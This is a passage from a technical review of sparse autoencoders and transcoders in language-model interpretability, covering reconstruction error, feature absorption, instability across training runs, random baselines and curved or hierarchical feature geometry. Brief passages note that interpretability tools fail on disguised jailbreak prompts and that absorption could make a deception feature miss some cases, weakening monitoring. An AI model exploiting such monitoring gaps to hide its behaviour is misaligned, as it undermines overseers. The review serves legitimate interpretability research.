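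Variance explained can mislead because it counts errors equally in every direction, while the model is far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, give an example from the last step, where the model turns an activation into scores for the possible outputs. Suppose this step multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1. An error of 0.1 along either direction adds 0.01 to the dictionary's squared error. But the error along the first direction adds 100 to the squared error in the scores, 10,000 times as much as the error along the second.

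Xiao and Wilson also trained dictionaries on three language models with and without this scaling. The dictionaries trained with it reproduced the scores better in 17 of 18 settings, while the others reproduced the unscaled activations better in all 18. Dictionaries tend to reproduce most accurately whatever their training objective rewards, and the usual objective doesn't measure what the model does with the activation next.

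### The missing London boroughs

Another way to find what a dictionary lacks is to check it for concepts the model clearly knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To look for a concept's feature, the researchers gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. This procedure would miss a feature that ranked below fifth or had a vague description, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher.

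They then ran the same test on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and compared the results with how often each name appears in text like the dictionary's training data. Elements named often almost always had a feature, and rarely named ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live features (those that still fired after training).

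| Dictionary size | Live features | Approximate frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | Once per million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | Once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | Once per 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a dictionary needs roughly a billion live features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The researchers couldn't tell whether the frequency that matters is the one in the model's training data or the one in the dictionary's, because the two data sets were very similar. If it is the dictionary's, training the dictionary on text about a particular subject could improve coverage of that subject without making the dictionary larger.

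A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Similar combinations may represent the missing boroughs, but someone searching the feature list for a borough's name would not find it.

Larger dictionaries also use some of their extra features on concepts that smaller ones already cover. The smallest dictionary's feature for San Francisco became two features in the next size up and eleven in the largest. Ameisen and colleagues saw the effect of this in Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and individual features covered fewer of the prompts as the transcoder grew.

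### Dark matter

Gao and colleagues found signs that some error would remain however large a dictionary became, which would mean that missing concepts are not the only cause. The error of their GPT-4 dictionaries fell predictably with size, but a formula fitted the results much better when it included a constant error that did not depend on the number of features. With 128 active features per token, the formula gives an error of about 23% of the variance for 16 million features and about 18% for an unlimited number. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain noise or some other structure that a sparse dictionary can't capture.

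Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error directly. They collected about 247,000 activations from texts run through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and computed the error h − ĥ for public dictionaries. They then looked for a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation, by minimising

‖(h − ĥ) − Bh‖².

On held-out activations, Bh accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. The paper's summary figure is about half. Linear probes predicted the error's size even better, accounting for 70 to 95% of its variation.

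Missing features would produce this kind of predictable error. Suppose a dictionary lacks the direction d for a concept that is active with strength s. The error then includes s times d. If d is nearly perpendicular to the other active directions, s is close to the projection d · h, so the missing piece is close to (d · h)d. That is a fixed matrix multiplied by h, which B can learn. A larger dictionary could also learn d, and the linearly predictable part of the error did shrink as dictionaries grew.

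In the middle layers of both Gemma models, by contrast, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant as a share of the activations' variance when dictionaries grew and the number of active features was held fixed. In other layers, it fell somewhat. It also seems to contain fewer undiscovered features. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the two parts separately, the one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so the division between the two parts may not be clean.

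Adding either the predictable or the unpredictable part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions by about as much as that part's size would suggest, so the unpredictable part is not harmless noise.

A poor encoder could also cause errors by choosing the wrong features from a good dictionary. To check this, the researchers kept the dictionary's directions fixed and used a slower search algorithm to choose the features and their strengths. The total error fell by only 3 to 5%, and the unpredictable part barely changed, so better encoding, at least with that algorithm, can't remove most of the error. One possible explanation for the remaining error is that some concepts lie along curves or in planes, which a few separate directions describe badly.

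These results suggest that larger dictionaries will add rare concepts but still leave part of the model's activity unexplained. Allowing more features to be active at once reduces the unexplained part but makes descriptions longer and harder to read. Larger dictionaries also did worst on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a passage that a small dictionary handles badly is likely to be difficult for a larger one too.

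### Error nodes and the prompts that can't be explained

In an attribution graph, whatever the dictionary fails to capture appears as error nodes. An error node has connections to later features but none from earlier ones, so a researcher who traces an answer back to one can't trace it any further. The graph shows how much the node influences the answer but not what it represents.

Even a modest share of error grows large over several steps. If every feature in a graph received 80% of its input from known sources and 20% from error nodes, a researcher could trace 64% of the influence back through two steps and 51% through three. Ameisen and colleagues measure both the share of important features' input that comes from known sources and the share of influence on the output that they can trace all the way back to the prompt. For one representative prompt in their 18-layer model, these scores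 were 0.80 and 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which tends to produce longer paths, they were 0.78 and 0.37.

Dictionaries leave out much more on some prompts. In one test, the user asked Haiku for password-stealing software, disguising the request with misspellings and random capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how Haiku had recognised the request as harmful. Ameisen and colleagues think there were so many error nodes because the prompt was very unlike ordinary text. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

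A graph can also leave out the main step without showing any error. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature on option B, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on which positions the attention heads read from, which the method takes as given.

Cross-layer transcoders may also leave out intermediate steps in a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model whose true computation is known. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output, and common sparsity penalties encouraged them to do so. Even a perfect reconstruction score would not rule out this problem, though the evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

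These obstacles help explain why Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku. They offer this as a rough estimate, since they chose the prompts and judged the explanations themselves. They also say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This success rate is good enough for finding interesting mechanisms to test, but an auditor who needs to explain a particular response can't count on getting an answer.

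### The cost of a larger dictionary

The compute needed to train a dictionary is roughly proportional to its number of features multiplied by the number of training tokens. Larger dictionaries also need more tokens, because rare concepts have to appear often enough for the dictionary to learn them. If the tokens must grow in proportion to the features, a dictionary with 100 times as many features takes 10,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4, with the tokens needed rising as the number of features to the power 0.65. At that rate, the larger dictionary would take about 2,000 times as much compute, although they expect this trend to break down for very large dictionaries.

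Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of cross-layer transcoders for two open models. The hours are for a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

Many research groups have the resources for these. The transcoder for Haiku was bigger, with 30 million features and about 16 billion training tokens. Training also requires activations from every layer for each token, which Anthropic saves to disk beforehand. For a model with Gaperon's 32 layers and 4,096-number stream, the feed-forward layers' inputs and outputs for 16 billion tokens would fill about 8 petabytes at two bytes per number, if a lab kept them all at once.

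Outside groups have mostly worked with smaller models. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, one public library for making attribution graphs first supported Gemma 2 2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, then added the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.

A dictionary for a single layer takes much less computing power, and Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on one for the middle layer. But Templeton and colleagues thought their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were probably orders of magnitude short of the full set of features, even in the one layer they studied. They expected that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model did, and concluded that researchers would need far more efficient methods.

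Outsiders can't calculate how much compute Sonnet's dictionaries took to train, because Anthropic withheld the model's size and removed the units from some of the graphs. The other figures here come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the compute needed for the largest models of late 2026. Gao and colleagues found that, within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy with the same number of active features. Unless training methods have become much more efficient, dictionaries for today's largest models will either take more compute to train or leave out more of the model.

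## Are the features the model's own or products of the method?

A dictionary can reproduce an activation accurately using features that play no part in the model's own computation. Which features it learns depends partly on its size, its training text and its random starting values. A feature that comes from the model should still appear when all of these change.

### Words that start with S

Larger dictionaries often divide a smaller one's feature into several, as happened with San Francisco. This is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues searched one Gemma 2 2B dictionary for a feature that fires on words starting with L and found two, one for lower-case "l" and one for capital "L". This does little harm, because a person can find both features and combine them.

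Absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on a special case, is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied it with spelling, where the right answer is known for every word. They prompted Gemma to name the first letter of a word, trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word, and looked for the dictionary feature closest to each probe. One feature in a dictionary of about 16,000 at layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S. It fired on every S-word in a test prompt except "short". Gemma can spell "short", and the probe classified it correctly, so the information was in the activation.

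The missing information came from another feature, which fires on variants of the word "short" and whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's. (Cosine similarity is the projection of one unit vector onto another, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) That is about a fifth of the S feature's similarity, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it lowered the model's score for the right letter far more than ablating any other feature did. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature, ablating it had almost no effect.

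Training favours this for the same reason it favours merging commas with punctuation. A toy example from the same study shows how it reduces the number of active features. Suppose a concept s is active on 25% of inputs, and a narrower concept t is active on 5%, only when s is. A faithful dictionary has one feature for each concept, while an absorbing dictionary has one feature for s that is inactive whenever t is active, and another that points along s + t.

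| | Faithful | Absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| Features active when only s is present (20% of inputs) | 1 | 1 |
| Features active when s and t are present (5%) | 2 | 1 |
| Average number of active features | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average L1 penalty, in multiples of λ | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on data like this, and it learned the absorbing solution. It recovered all the concepts perfectly when they were made independent.

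"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model dictionary it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found it more often in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly replaces it. Absorption is a serious problem for monitoring, because a feature that seems to detect deception could fail to activate on one particular kind of deception, and the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal the gap.

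### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

Matryoshka dictionaries reduce absorption by making their first features reconstruct activations without the later, narrower ones. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) imposes the hierarchy more directly by assigning narrower features to parents and setting a feature's strength to zero whenever its parent is inactive. If "starts with S" is the parent of "short", the "short" feature can fire on that word only if "starts with S" fires too. During training, the method periodically moves dead features to new parents, favouring parents that fire often or on activations the dictionary reconstructs badly.

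Two features can fire together without being parent and child. Cao and colleagues describe a feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", that also fired very weakly on political words such as "Republican". The usual test checks only whether the parent is active whenever the child is, so the time feature counted as the parent of a feature for politics. They therefore also require the parent's direction to contribute to the child's concept. Their trees of features matched or outperformed earlier designs on absorption, splitting and reconstruction.

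Both designs repair gaps in general features, but that doesn't show that the model organises its concepts in the same way. A tree also allows each feature only one parent, although a feature for Einstein could reasonably belong under both physics and Germany.

### Training the same dictionary twice

An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed.

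Features come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each feature with a unique partner in the other dictionary and maximizes the average similarity. They ran it once on the features' directions and once on their encoder rows. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features passed. For two dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

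Adding more runs only slowly reduces the share of features without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. Some of these unshared features are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity well, but the feature matched to it in another dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Any single run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find.

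Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training problem having many distinct solutions that no small adjustment can improve. The fraction of features shared between runs fell when they made dictionaries larger or allowed more active features, and rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK dictionaries did. The features that fired most often were generally the ones that all the runs shared.

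### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a larger dictionary only splits a smaller one's features into more detailed ones. They trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, then inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rose, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, so the reconstruction now included it twice.

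Larger dictionaries contained both kinds. Some of the overlapping features resembled several features of the smaller dictionary at once, which suggests that features had merged instead of splitting. The researchers illustrate this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each of three colours and three shapes has six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This description is sparser, but the larger dictionary no longer has a separate feature for blue.

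To look for merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's feature directions. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts it found often resembled features of smaller dictionaries, so enlarging the dictionary had not brought its features closer to indivisible units. They doubt that larger dictionaries will converge on a single correct list, and recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

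### Scores from random networks and random dictionaries

Comparing dictionaries can show that they differ, but not whether any of them is right. Another approach is to remove what a dictionary is supposed to find and see whether its scores drop. Bricken and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on a shuffled transformer, and the dictionary's labels scored highly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested dictionaries on transformers with randomised weights. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the average scores were similar to those for trained transformers in several settings.

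A dictionary trained on a random network's activations can produce features that are easy to label, even though the network has learned nothing. The activations still depend on the text, which is full of recurring words and topics, and the dictionary can pick up those regularities.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the dictionary. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream is 2,304 numbers wide, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

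- The feature directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts the encoder.
- The encoder rows stay random, and training adjusts only the features' thresholds and directions.
- The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The researchers used four measures. The first was the fraction of variance explained. To measure interpretability, they had a language model predict from a feature's label which texts would activate the feature. For probing, they chose the single feature that best detected a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment. For editing, they changed one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, and checked whether related facts, such as the language spoken there, stayed the same.

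| Measure | Ordinary training | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The 0.79 comes from the third baseline, while the two with fully random parts explained only 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance and did worse at editing. The third baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can still change a lot during training. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. However, 0.6 would not count as a match in Paulo and Belrose's test.

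The results for fully random parts are harder to dismiss. With random encoder rows, about 30% of features still had interpretability scores above 0.7. In one comparison, probing accuracy was 0.70 with both random directions and ordinary training. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. They present the work as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Like control tasks for probes, their baselines check how much of a good score could come from the method itself.

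Another test used artificial activations built from known directions, so the answers could be checked. Each activation had 100 entries and was the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. The dictionaries had the right number of features and the right average number active. When every true feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

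The experiment is a demanding test because its active features interfere with each other strongly. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, positive or negative, so the 19 other active features change a feature's projection by about 0.44, when a feature's typical strength is 1. The same calculation gives about 0.26 for Gemma, with 160 features active in 2,304 dimensions. The experiment shows that a dictionary can explain most of the variance with almost entirely wrong features, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real models.

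### When does an autoencoder find the true features?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, approached the question mathematically. Let x be the list of true feature strengths, and let W be a matrix whose columns are the true directions. The activation is then h = Wx. Each true feature is independently inactive with probability S. The autoencoder they analyse is simpler than the ones researchers use. It has no offsets or L1 penalty, and a single matrix V serves as both encoder and decoder:

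f = ReLU(Vh), ĥ = Vᵀf.

Here Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged. Cui and colleagues prove that V = Wᵀ minimises the reconstruction error when the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, like the triangle of a, b and c earlier. The autoencoder has then found the right directions, but the strengths it reports are

f = ReLU(WᵀWx),

and these can be badly wrong. Take the triangle, in which each direction has a projection of −0.5 onto the others, and let the true strengths be 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The first reported strength is 0.7 − 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.3. The second is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3) = 0. The third is 0.3 − 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.5) = −0.3, which the ReLU turns into 0. Three features are active, but the autoencoder reports one, at less than half its strength. The researchers call these two errors shrinking and vanishing.

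They do show that as S approaches 1, the same solution recovers the true strengths exactly, provided that no two directions have a positive projection onto each other. If the dictionary has exactly as many features as there are true ones, this solution is also unique, apart from the order of the features. In this limit, almost every activation contains at most one active feature, so there is no interference.

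That condition is stricter than "sparse" usually implies. With 10,000 true features, each active on 0.1% of tokens, an average token would have ten active features. Dictionaries for language models typically use dozens or hundreds per token, so the guarantee does not cover them. But the theorem doesn't prove that real dictionaries fail. A real encoder's thresholds can screen out weak interference, and directions in a wide residual stream can overlap much less than those in a triangle. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that the idealised assumptions limit how far the result applies to language models.

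For less sparse cases, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to reconstruction errors in the entries of the activation that mix many concepts. In their experiments, this made features easier to interpret.

### The case for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that the instability of dictionaries is compatible with a single true list of features, which they call atoms. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K atoms from a very long list. They prove that if the atoms occur in varied enough combinations, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with a smaller K. Any dictionary with fewer features must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

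Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than the full list, so the more useful result concerns dictionaries that are too small. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every atom outside the m most common. A dictionary of m features recovers atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the dictionary's size. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms pass the test, starting with the most common. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the common atoms that a smaller one found and add rarer ones.

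The guarantee is weak. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and only about the first √(m/C) atoms pass. With C = 1, that is 22 atoms for a dictionary of 512 features and 362 for one of 131,072. In the researchers' simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share. The proof also requires that the dictionary allow K active features, that its error be within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and that no two atoms always appear together. A second theorem shows that when one atom is general, such as "starts with S", and another is specific, such as "short", a large enough dictionary has a feature for each that fires in the right places.

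The theory makes three predictions that are testable without knowing the atoms. Peng and colleagues tested them on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, typically for use in search. The researchers trained TopK dictionaries on about 90 million of these vectors, in nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 features.

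The first prediction is that many features in a small dictionary reappear in every larger one. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of features for the Google model and 69.4% for the Nvidia model had a match in all five larger sizes, again with a similarity of at least 0.7. Common features were more likely to reappear.

Second, dictionaries trained on different texts share features. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched, depending on the pair of data sets. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, at most 15% of the directions matched, and usually almost none did.

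The third and most surprising prediction is that a general feature that disappears through absorption as dictionaries grow should return when they grow further. The researchers tested this with the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species. On average, dictionaries of about 65,000 or 131,000 features identified the categories best at every level. For the Google model, the table shows how often one feature for words starting with "a" fired on four groups of such words.

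| Dictionary size | "ab" words | "ah" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The middle row shows the same failure that Chanin and colleagues found with "short". The dictionary with 2,048 features has separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each includes part of the direction for "a". In the largest dictionary, the general feature for "a" works again.

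The number of active features matters here as well as dictionary size. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use 128 features at once, as the largest did. This fits the way TopK works, since it favors merged features only when few features can be active at once, whereas an L1 penalty favors them at any dictionary size.

### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The disagreement is partly about whether to consider the share of features that are stable or the number. Peng and colleagues also retrained three dictionaries for the Google model with different seeds.

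| Dictionary size | Features found with both seeds | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of reproducible features falls with size, as Paulo and Belrose found, but the number of reproducible features grows 38-fold. Both results are consistent with a dictionary having a stable core of common features and a growing collection of rarer ones that vary from run to run. Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data also fit, since their dictionaries recovered mostly the common features.

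Leask and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to keep merging concepts, while Peng and colleagues expect the merged features to separate once the dictionary is large enough and can use enough features at once. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. But when Leask and colleagues swapped in overlapping features from a larger dictionary, those features described the same information with fewer active at once on average. Neither study shows what would happen under the other's conditions.

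Allowing more active features is not a safe remedy by itself. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features in less sparse dictionaries missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test on artificial data in which TopK's recovery of the true features fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active features rose from 20 to 50. Under the theory of atomic features, a dictionary must allow the right number of active features, and nobody knows that number for a real language model.

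Stability is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the training objective favours a particular mistake, every run can make it, and the resulting feature will look reproducible. L1 dictionaries are more consistent with each other than TopK dictionaries are, yet the L1 penalty always rewards absorption. So a feature that recurs across seeds, sizes and data sets is probably not an accident of one training run, but it could still be a product of the method or a pattern in the text. As with probes, only interventions can provide evidence that the model uses the feature. That evidence matters most for rare features from a single dictionary, because they are the least likely to recur.

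It is also unclear how far the results for embedding models apply to models that write text. An embedding summarises a whole passage, while an activation in the residual stream belongs to one token and also has to carry the information later layers use to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on the residual stream next. Running the same tests on a network with random weights would also help, because any features that still appeared there could not be something the model had learned.

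## Is the structure a list of separate directions?

People use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for two claims about how models store concepts. The weak claim is that many concepts have a direction, which the experiments on sentiment, Othello and emotions support well. The strong claim, which feature dictionaries assume, is that everything in an activation is a sum of separate directions, with one concept to each.

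If the strong form is false, a dictionary can still reconstruct activations accurately, but it may split one piece of structure into many features. Someone who reads the features one at a time could then miss how they fit together.

### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week don't fit well on a single direction, because a line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends although they are neighbours. A circle can place every day between its two neighbours, but it takes two coordinates.

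Suppose the days are evenly spaced, 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Saturday at (−0.22, −0.97). Adding three days is a rotation of about 154 degrees, which turns (x, y) into

(−0.90x − 0.43y, 0.43x − 0.90y).

For Saturday this gives (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday. The same rule works from any starting day.

If a dictionary had one feature per day of the week, the features' labels and strengths would identify the day but not the order of the days. Only the Saturday feature fires on Saturday, and that list of strengths differs from Sunday's by exactly as much as from Wednesday's. Adding three days would become seven separate connections, from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday to Friday and so on. The features' directions may still preserve the order, since neighbouring days on the circle have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and days three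 apart have one of −0.90.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles like this in real models. They define a feature as needing several dimensions if no rotation splits it into independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together. A circle can't be split into independent quantities because its coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1 however it is rotated, so each coordinate constrains the other.

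They then grouped dictionary features with similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting shapes. Of 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, and each formed a circle in calendar order.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8, about as many as guessing would, so having the circle does not mean a model can calculate with it.

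In Mistral and Llama, researchers moved the activation from one day's point to another's on the circle representing days of the week, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. In one layer of Mistral, they repeated the test with the plane they had found by grouping dictionary features. The new answer then led the old one by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted to labelled days.

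Engels and colleagues therefore keep the idea that an activation is a sum of a few parts, but allow each part to be a plane or a larger subspace. They found few other interpretable features of this kind and couldn't tell whether these are rare or their search was too weak.

### How Claude decides when to break a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a more elaborate curve in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied text with a fixed maximum line width, as in old emails and court rulings, where a new line starts when the next word won't fit. Haiku predicts these breaks well, although its input includes neither the number of characters in each token nor the line width. The model has to count the characters on the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

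The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to account for 95% of their variation. A single direction therefore doesn't capture all of that variation, although a linear probe on an early layer predicted the current character count with an R² of 0.985.

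Ten dictionary features cover this curve in overlapping ranges. For example, one fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. The ten features together reproduce the 150 averages closely, with slight kinks. Dictionaries of other sizes learned similar ranges, so this division is probably not an accident of one training run.

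The curve makes it easier for attention heads to compare the count with the line width. A head scores a pair of positions with a dot product. If each quantity were a single number, the dot product would multiply them, giving a result that keeps growing as either one grows. On a unit circle, points at angles α and β have a dot product of cos(α − β), which is highest when the angles match.

Some of Haiku's heads similarly rotate the more complicated curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The score then peaks when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. One of these heads gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, but others have different offsets, and the heads' combined output distinguishes the two cases.

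In later layers, Haiku represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a weighted sum can subtract one from the other. In one of the study's prompts, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current one has 42, leaving 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 characters with its space and full stop. Since 8 − 10 is negative, Haiku starts a new line.

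To check this account, the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different count, which changed whether Haiku broke the line. Removing the six dimensions harmed its predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. They also created a kind of optical illusion by inserting "@@", a marker used in lists of code changes, into ordinary prose. Some counting heads respond to "@@", and inserting it disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

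The dictionary was essential to finding this mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probes and patching but made little progress, because they did not know which quantities to look for. But the features alone were confusing, because dozens of them seemed vaguely related to line breaks. The researchers call this fragmentation a "complexity tax", and the curve gave them a simpler description of the same computation.

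Other quantities may not have such a tidy form. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested four tasks, including bracket depth and indentation, in Gemma and Qwen models. They found tiled curves where the model could compute the quantity from individual tokens, but higher-dimensional or incoherent representations where the task required combining positions or extracting meaning.

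### Categories within categories

Hierarchies are another kind of structure that a list of features leaves out. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's geometry contains them. They give a concept such as "animal" a vector, **a**, that has the same projection onto every animal word's vector in the unembedding. If **m** is the vector for "mammal", moving from **a** to **m** should make the next word more specific without changing whether it is an animal. The difference should therefore be perpendicular to **a**:

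**a** · (**m** − **a**) = 0.

A mammal vector is then the animal vector plus a part perpendicular to it, much as the comma in the earlier example was punctuation plus something specific to commas. A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile forms the corners of a shape called a polytope. Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma and Llama 3 and found the expected geometry. They used more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

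*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* finds similar right angles and polytopes where they shouldn't appear, both for categories of random, unrelated words and with an untrained unembedding. It also finds that joy and sadness are perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

Part of the explanation is that Park and colleagues first rescale the space so that word vectors vary equally in all directions, which makes most of them nearly perpendicular. Suppose three unrelated words have perpendicular unit vectors **x**, **y** and **z**, and we invent a category for them with the vector **c** = (**x** + **y** + **z**)/3. Then **c** · **x** and **c** · **c** are both 1/3, so **c** · (**x** − **c**) = 0 and the invented category passes the test for a hierarchy.

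These controls mean that right angles are poor evidence of what a model has learned, but they don't rule out hierarchical structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) instead examines the directions along which word vectors vary most. The leading directions separate broad branches of WordNet, and later ones separate finer branches. This pattern doesn't require exact right angles. The paper derives it from how often words appear near each other and also finds it in language models.

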